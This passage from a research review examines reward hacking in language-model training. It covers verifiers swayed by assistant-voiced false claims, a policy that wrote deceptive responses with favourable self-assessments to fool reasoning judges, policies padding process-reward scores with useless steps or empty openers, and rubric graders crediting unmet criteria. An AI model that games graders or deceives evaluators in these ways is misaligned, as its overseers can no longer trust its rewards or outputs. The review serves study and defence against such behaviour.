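For q = 0.2 this is 0.06, so voting removes most of the occasional errors. For q = 0.9 it is 0.99, so voting makes a common error almost certain. The experiment changed the prompt and added voting at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

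### How a response can steer the grader's reasoning

A generative verifier that reasons first produces two things in order, a piece of reasoning r and a verdict. If x stands for everything in its prompt, including the policy's response, then

P(YES | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(YES | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the verifier might write. The response is part of x, so it can influence the verdict directly, and it can also influence which reasoning the verifier writes. The verdict then depends on that reasoning, including any false statement in it.

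The verifier that described an opening brace as a set containing 0.3 went wrong in this way. Accepting the answer followed fairly naturally from that description.

Some responses in Huang and colleagues' test are written in the voice of an AI assistant that already knows the answer is correct, and a verifier can continue from that false claim. The researchers' fine-tuned 1.5B verifier accepted 35% of these responses, and General-Verifier accepted 22%.

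A discriminative verifier produces a verdict directly from x, without generating intermediate text that the response could distort. The response can still influence the verdict. xVerify-3B accepted 0.2% of the same responses.

This difference in format can't explain all of xVerify's advantage, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted most empty responses even when it answered directly. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a two-way choice also teaches a verifier to judge only whether the answer is right, whereas a model trained to write explanations may learn misleading associations with style. Results from the smallest xVerify model support the idea that training matters a lot. With only half a billion parameters, it accepted 0.1% of the bad responses on average and 0.4% of the worst kind, which is better than the 72B model that had no such training.

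The verifiers in this test differ in their base models and training data as well as in format. Separating the effect of format from that of training would require training the same model on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once without.

### A training run with xVerify

Huang and colleagues also trained a model on DeepScaleR using a hybrid grader that combined math-verify with xVerify-3B, again with GPT-4o as an independent check.

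| Training step | 50 | 250 | 350 | 450 | 550 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from the hybrid grader | 0.433 | 0.508 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.556 |
| Reward according to GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.505 | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | 6.9 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

The gap between the two rewards never exceeded 0.0036, or about four responses in a thousand, and it didn't grow. The run with the fine-tuned generative verifier had already gone wrong at about step 450. The xVerify policy also did well on AIME 2024, where the best checkpoints of the other DeepScaleR runs scored between 15.3% and 20.4%. These scores fluctuate a lot, though, and the xVerify policy's score had dropped to 16.2% at step 400.

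This is good evidence that a discriminative verifier can survive a normal training run, but weaker evidence that its format is the reason it survived, because the untrained generative verifier survived its run on the same problems too. Huang and colleagues also report only one run with xVerify.

### Reasoning judges where there is no reference answer

xVerify has a reference answer to compare with, but judges of tasks such as essay writing have none. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning helps such judges. They built reasoning and non-reasoning judges from the same family of models and trained policies against both:

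1. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores responses to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. It serves as the *gold-standard judge*, which means that the experiment treats its scores as the truth.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learn to reproduce these scores. Non-reasoning judges learn to output the score alone. Reasoning judges first learn to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well, and then practise predicting its scores by reinforcement learning.
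3. A policy trains with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judge's scores as its reward.
4. The gold-standard judge scores the policy's responses to 1,000 new instructions.

Nearly all policies trained against non-reasoning judges reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but the gold-standard judge's scores for these policies rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14B parameters, generally delayed the fall and let the policy reach a higher gold-standard score first. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the fall at any strength tested.

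These judges were trained for the task and output a score directly, as a discriminative verifier outputs a verdict. Neither property protected them when they had no reference answer.

By the experiment's standard, the 4B and 8B reasoning judges succeeded. The policies trained against them also got almost the highest possible reward, but their scores from the gold-standard judge kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

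The table shows what this success depended on. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, which measures how closely each small judge's scores match the gold-standard judge's.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold-standard judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |
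| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | more severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | better, but below full-length reasoning |

The 8B judge's full-length reasoning averaged about 980 tokens. Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses was again a poor guide to the results of training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the gold standard scored the policies trained against the 14B judge much lower. Size still mattered for reasoning judges. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge deteriorated, though less severely than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the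 same size.

### The high scores came from deceptive responses

Liu and colleagues then read the responses of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote deceptive responses that included a favorable self-assessment. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores even though its prompt already contained a warning about responses written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this specific strategy, and the judge still didn't detect it.

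The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the 250 creative writing tasks, meaning GPT-4.1 preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The small policy outscored Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and Qwen2.5-72B (15.5%) on these tasks. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical questions, which use a different baseline. A second policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, also used deceptive text and inflated self-assessments. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions.

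The policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

The exploit may have transferred to the gold-standard judge because the small judge learned to imitate its reasoning. A small judge that learns only scores probably has its own weaknesses, and exploiting them doesn't raise a policy's scores from the gold standard. If the small judge also learns the gold standard's reasoning, it may pick up the same weaknesses, which the policy can then discover in training. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from the other benefits of imitation.

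Reasoning made the judges harder to exploit in the ways that had worked on the non-reasoning judges, and it brought their scores closer to those of a stronger model. But the policies found a new exploit, which was harder to notice because it didn't produce the usual warning sign, a gap between the training reward and a second judge's score. A developer who relies on that warning needs a second judge that the first has not learned from. Even that may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and still didn't detect the deception, which was found by reading a sample of the responses. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether a judge from another developer would have detected it.

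## Does scoring each step, or each item of a rubric, prevent it?

Scoring each step or rubric item doesn't prevent graders from rewarding the appearance of reasoning, although it can improve training under the right conditions. Policies trained only on step scores have ended up writing "Thank you." or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Policies trained on rubrics have learned to meet more of the criteria while other judges rated their responses worse overall. Step scores have worked best when the reward also depended on correct answers, or when a program checked the steps.

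### Training a process reward model

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step is labelled correct or incorrect. People can write the labels, as they did for the public dataset PRM800K, or a program can estimate them. To label a step, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, cut the solution off after that step and had a language model finish it eight times. They labelled the step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer.

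The model then learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far. For step k, the usual training loss is

−[y_k · log r_k + (1 − y_k) · log(1 − r_k)]

where y_k is the label (1 or 0) and r_k is the model's score. The loss is small when the score is close to the label.

Neither kind of label measures how much a step contributes. "Let's read the question carefully" contains no mistake, and a model can still solve the problem after it. A process reward model that predicts these labels accurately should therefore give this step a high score.

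The training program has to combine the step scores into a reward, usually by taking their sum, their mean or their minimum. The table applies all three to Ali's problem, with invented scores. The correct solution has three steps: half of $100 is $50, Leila gives Ali $50, and 21 plus 50 is 71. The wrong solution, which gives Ali $60.50, halves the wrong amount in its second step. A harmless step, such as "Let's read the question carefully", scores 0.95.

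| Response (invented scores) | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Correct, plus two harmless steps | the same, plus 0.95 twice | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, plus two harmless steps | the same, plus 0.95 twice | 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| One harmless step and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

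A sum adds 0.95 for every harmless step, so padding the wrong solution with two of them raises its score above that of the unpadded correct one. The mean also rises, though it can't grow without limit. The minimum doesn't change, because a harmless step is never the worst step in a real solution. But the last row shows that under both the minimum and the mean, a response that never attempts the problem beats the correct solution, because it has no bad step.

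### Policies that padded their solutions

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues found that rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores can make it worse at math. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on math problems with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, using the sum of the step scores plus a bonus for a correct final answer as the reward. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on the bonus alone raised this to 30.6%, but training on the bonus and step scores together lowered it to 11.2% within one pass through the training data.

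The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps. Its response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence began with "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Establish formula.", which all scored above 0.95. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. One of them, "nothing", scored only 0.13, but it still raised the total because the step scores were added together. They brought the response's total reward to 146, while the bonus for a correct answer was 5 in the team's main experiments.

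Gao and colleagues tested two ways to put a ceiling on the total:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps cost something.
- **Delta** rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the program adds these up, everything cancels except the first step's score, so extra steps can't raise the total.

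With both in place, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with training on correct answers alone. Standardising the scores, a more common remedy, only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

DeepSeek decided against using learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that these models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The team had tried scoring steps with process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether it was correct.

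DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with hand-written rules that checked the final answer and the format, instead of scoring each step. During this training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't require step scores, at least where rules can check the answers. The final DeepSeek-R1 did use learned reward models for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

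### Paying for the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that the sum was the main cause of the trouble. Developers who use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions usually compare the solutions' lowest scores, and Cheng and colleagues brought the same rule into training. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. (In practice they approximate this by giving low scores much more weight.)

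They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and measured its average score on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and the table gives their level at step 80. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. In one example, summing the scores made introductory "thinking" steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps after them less likely, which pushed the policy towards announcing a solution without writing one.

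Rewarding the minimum step score worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and took roughly 30% as many training steps. The combined reward's lead is uncertain, because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined policy scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three policies average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint.

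The minimum didn't prevent reward hacking either. At training step 270, the reward from step scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, as shown in the last row of the table for Ali's problem. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. According to Cheng and colleagues, these models score each step from the text before it, so they can't take into account that a solution will never follow.

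Providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable, but that protection depends on how the two rewards are weighted. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with a different policy, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and within five updates almost all its responses were like this.

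### What do step scores respond to?

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open process reward models. Two of the models are from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the chance of eventual success, so the reward is the last step's score. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, so the reward is the lowest step score.

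In the first test, GPT-4o rewrote existing solutions or their questions. Some rewrites changed only the style and should not have affected the score. Others broke the reasoning or its connection to the question and should have lowered the score a lot.

| Average change in score | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
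| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the style half of the test. They were much less consistent about logic, and a solution often kept most of its score even when it answered an entirely different question. It is less clear which model misses which fault, because the paper's text and averages conflict. The text describes Skywork as reliably catching swapped questions and Qwen as mostly missing them, but the average score drops more for Qwen. Some of the added assumptions may also be harmless. In the published example, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before.

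The second test used gradient-based search to find text that raises the score of a flawed solution. The smallest Skywork model's average score on unseen problems rose from 0.31 to 0.92, but the 7B Skywork model's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell. Each average covers only eight solutions.

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using step scores as the only reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which combines two rather different runs:

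- With the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions.
- With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The second policy's grader was trained to find errors in individual steps, but the policy still ended up producing a reasoning opener, much like the policy that collapsed into "Thought Process:". An opener contains no errors, so even its lowest step score is high.

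The low accuracy is weaker evidence than the high reward. AIME problems are very hard for a policy this small, so accuracy might have stayed near zero even with correct answers as the reward, and there was no comparison run to check this.

Tiwari and colleagues also attribute 43% of the reward gain to style. This figure comes from the small Skywork model only. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

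| Solutions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rephrasing took away 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169, and 0.169 / 0.395 is 43%.

The other 57% of the gain remains after rewording. It isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved, and it could include steps that look substantial but are wrong. The calculation also assumes that rephrasing has no effect of its own. That was nearly true in the first test, but that test used the 7B Skywork model.

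The loss of 0.169 is large for a kind of grader whose scores barely changed with rephrasing in the first test. The smaller model may be more sensitive to style. Or training may have produced particular wordings that the grader overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. A test on ordinary solutions would then miss the weakness.

### When do step scores help?

The successful uses limit how much a policy can gain by getting high scores from the process reward model. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses step scores to choose which responses to train on, rather than as a reward. The policy writes more responses than training needs, and a verifier sorts them into right and wrong. The method keeps the right ones with the highest average step scores, and wrong ones picked either at random or for their low scores. It also marks down responses with a single step or too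 many steps. The policy then trains on the selected responses with an ordinary outcome reward, so a wrong answer can't earn any reward by looking good.

The filter helps, but it is imprecise. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the responses with correct answers, it removed 66% of those that Claude judged to have flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. Ye and colleagues still report improvements in both accuracy and reasoning quality, with accuracy gains almost two points larger than those of comparison methods using the same amount of compute.

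A related method keeps step scores in the reward but stops them from favouring wrong solutions as a group. For each problem, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the step bonuses of the wrong solutions and subtracts that average from each wrong solution's bonus. A fluent wrong solution can then score higher than other wrong solutions, but the reward for a correct answer remains the stronger signal.

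Developers can also replace the learned model with something harder to exploit. Several methods listed in *Attention as a Compass* (2025) estimate a step's value during training by having the policy continue from that step many times. This estimate isn't needed when a program can check the steps. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used logic puzzles with known correct derivations and gave the policy credit for matching the derivation only if its answer was also right. Rewarding answers alone made the policy worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts. Giving the derivation a fifth of the weight in the reward reversed the decline.

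*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares a program with a language model as the source of step rewards for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o rated the reasoning at 3.4 on average when the program had checked the steps, and at 2.2 when GPT-4o-mini had judged them. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini often wrote informal "thinking-out-loud" text. The researchers suspect that the judge took a self-questioning style as a sign of careful reasoning. If so, step-level rewards taught the policy to write reasoning markers.

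### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight. Developers use rubrics where there is no single correct answer to check, as with medical advice. A language model decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is

R = Σ w_k · g_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the grader decides that the response meets it and 0 if not. This is a sum with a ceiling, because the reward can't exceed 1. A policy can't collect reward by repeating itself, but it can by persuading the grader that it has met more criteria.

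*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as grader and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but was not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to its grader. They then measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

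| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | First measurement | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 63% | 75% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A stronger grader greatly reduced the false credit but did not eliminate it.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and a warning about kidney disease (an invented example), the grader might give credit for the dose alone. In 35%, the grader credited something the response had only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general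 topic in place of the specific claim the criterion required.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models at every checkpoint isn't always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no outside grader. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, and it compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. The rubric goes into the policy's prompt, and the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 questions.
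2. The policy's own probabilities give the average log-probability per token of each response, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without.
3. The gap is the second value minus the first, averaged over all the responses.

Suppose the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is then −0.3, so the policy is less likely to write these responses when it hasn't seen the rubric. As it learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being shown the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

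Within each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward that the panel would have given, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, both peaked partway through training, while the training reward was at or near its highest at the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

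### What the rubric leaves out

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures only how fully the policy has learned the rubric. In the runs with gpt-oss-120b, both the gap and the panel's rubric scores kept improving until the end. Yet the panel models preferred the untrained model's response on 78% of medical questions when they compared whole responses without a rubric, though they preferred the trained model's on 86% when they used the rubric.

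On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubric changed like this:

| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out. A false statement that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score, and a longer response has more chances to satisfy the criteria. The trained policies wrote longer responses with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

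This explanation is plausible but untested, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. A judge without a rubric has no answer key either, so its ratings of factual correctness may contain errors too.

Two later proposals address different parts of the problem. Rubric Dropout, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. That may make it harder to exploit a particular criterion, but it can't add a missing one. RubricArmor instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, so it could add a missing penalty for false statements.

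## Where does the "wait, let me check" language of reasoning models come from?

Reasoning models mostly pick up this language from text they learn to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then make the phrases more common, leave them about as common as before or eliminate them, even when the grader checks only the final answer.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim to the contrary came from DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and based the reward only on the final answer and the format. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here"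 and started the derivation again.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents "wait, let me check" language as a reasoning strategy that the model developed without being taught, and supports this with word counts. Three people chose ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "check", and the number of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

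The timing of those spikes is hard to interpret because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the extra "waits" may have appeared only because responses could be longer.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Researchers running smaller replications soon reported aha moments too. Zeng, Huang and colleagues saw self-reflection emerge after a few steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

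Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, tested base models from several families on 500 MATH questions, sampling 40,000 responses from each model. Every family except Llama 3 produced phrases such as "recheck" or "let's think again". The phrases differed between families, probably because their pretraining data differed. The researchers also found that, even before further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected itself on the example question that Zeng and colleagues had published.

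Liu and colleagues also coined the term "superficial self-reflection". In one of their examples, the model reaches the correct answer, x = 12, then changes it to x = 4 while reflecting. In another, it keeps reflecting and never reaches an answer. Most of the reflection keywords from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in wrong responses, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model solves only about a third of MATH problems with a similar prompt. Even randomly placed words would appear mostly in wrong responses.

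These tests didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), using 500 MATH questions and R1-Zero's own prompt. The base model already produced a fair number of reflections. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy. They sampled 100 responses to each question that had prompted reflection. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still be useful, because the model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly.

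In their measurements on the MATH questions, R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. If the responses behind DeepSeek's word counts grew by a similar amount, the ten reflective words didn't become any more frequent per page. But length can't explain the whole rise of "wait", which was almost absent at first.

The evidence from base models contradicts the claim that reflection first appears during reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning may still play an important role. A base model may reflect rarely and badly, and training may make it reflect more often and with better results. Liu and colleagues describe the training as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

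### What does a keyword count measure?

The answer depends heavily on the list of keywords. *The Value Axis*, for example, counts a response as backtracking if it contains a phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me recheck". The table applies three lists to four pieces of text. The third text is invented.

| Text in a response | DeepSeek's ten words | Liu and colleagues' keywords | *The Value Axis* phrases |
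| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait, I'm overthinking" | counted | not counted | counted |
| "increase k and check again" | counted | counted | not counted |
| "But x is positive" | counted | not counted | not counted |
| "8*35 is 280 which is too high" | not counted | not counted | not counted |

Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because it produced too many false alarms, whereas *The Value Axis* (2026) includes it. The second text in the table is also a false alarm, because the solution only describes a search through the values of k. The last text is a real check without a keyword.

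To reduce false alarms, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini look for reflection, and counted it only when the keyword search found it too. GPT-4o-mini made mistakes as well, such as labelling a plain search for a multiple of 3 and 4 as reflection. This rule removes many of these errors, but it also excludes every real check that contains no keyword.

Even an accurate count of a word such as "wait" combines different uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the model's answer becomes probable. Before that point, the model is often extending or reconsidering its reasoning, and afterwards it is usually double-checking or summarising.

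### Tracing "wait" through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the word "wait" in reasoning models. They measured how often 120 models write it on mathematics problems and, where possible, compared the models with their base models. They treated a rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens as near-absence. In the table, *reasoning traces* are written-out solutions, typically from another reasoning model.

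| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the first row did improve the models, raising accuracy on MATH-500 by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One 32-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The starting score is low partly because the prompt didn't suit the base model.)

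OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so it is possible to measure when the word becomes common. It appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after *mid-training*, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13.

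This rise depended on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, and after 400 steps the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, compared with a rise to 1.58 times at the same point in the developers' run.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use "wait", on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and it didn't write the word once in 3 million tokens. Many responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, which could have favoured shorter responses without the word. But "wait" also almost disappeared in a run with a much higher limit.

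A model can check its work without writing "wait". Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with an algorithm called DAPO and saw the model correct its own errors during training. Kou and colleagues found almost no "waits" in an already released model trained from the same base model with the same algorithm.

Measuring how often a model revises its reasoning, instead of counting the word "wait", is also difficult because people and language model judges can disagree about whether revision increased. People labelled 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, and by their labels the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model judge's labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge, like the people, found an increase.

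The study covers reinforcement learning only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't include R1-Zero, which is far larger. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "wait" occasionally, so here too training seems to have made the word more frequent rather than introduced it.

### How a reward for answers can spread a phrase

R1-Zero's grader checked only the answer and the format, so it didn't reward "wait" directly. The word could still become more common, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

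Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question and three are right. Two of the right responses contain "wait", and so does one of the five wrong ones. Each right response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The three responses with "wait" have an average advantage of +0.60, so training makes the word more likely.

In general, let q be the share of responses that contain the phrase, c₁ the accuracy of those responses, c₀ the accuracy of the others and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of responses with the phrase is

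(1 − q)(c₁ − c₀) / σ

This is the conditional advantage from Egashira and colleagues' experiment with planted phrases. It is positive whenever responses with the phrase are right more often than responses without it, whatever the reason. The phrase may lead the policy to find a mistake, or it may merely accompany something else that helps. If fine-tuning taught the policy both to write "wait" and to try more cases, and only trying more cases raises accuracy, the word still becomes more common along with the extra cases.

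GRPO's length adjustment may add to the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response, so training does little to discourage such responses, even if they are full of retries. In their experiments, removing the adjustment made wrong responses much shorter.

If a grader treats "Wait, let me check" as a sign of care, it may give a wrong solution more credit for containing the phrase. Training can then make the phrase more common even if the responses containing it are no more accurate.

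A developer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the grader's false positive rate with and without the phrase. Counting "waits" doesn't help, because the number rises in both cases.

Accompaniment follows from how GRPO works, but none of these studies measured c₁ and c₀ while "wait" was becoming more common, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in any particular run accompaniment explains.

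### Models that already check their work learn more

Reflection matters even though it starts in the base model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of about the same size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

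Before training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working) much more than Llama did. Llama is also the family in which Liu and colleagues found no reflection keywords. To test whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues prepared Llama in several ways before reinforcement learning:

| Preparation of Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
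| --- | --- |
| None | about 30% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that verify and backtrack | similar to Qwen |
| The same, using only solutions with wrong answers | as good as with correct solutions |
| Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | 30–35% |
| More pretraining on mathematical text rich in these behaviours | similar to Qwen |
| More pretraining on mathematical text with few of them | limited improvement |

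The filler result shows that longer responses alone weren't enough. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, but those solutions still included the steps of trying combinations, comparing the results with the target and trying again. Llama could learn that procedure from them, and reinforcement learning could then favour the attempts that succeeded.

The experiment therefore supports the value of checking, but it doesn't show that the language of checking has any value. Testing that would require another control, in which Llama learned from solutions that contain "let me verify" but no actual verification. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well, so checking may help less on other tasks.

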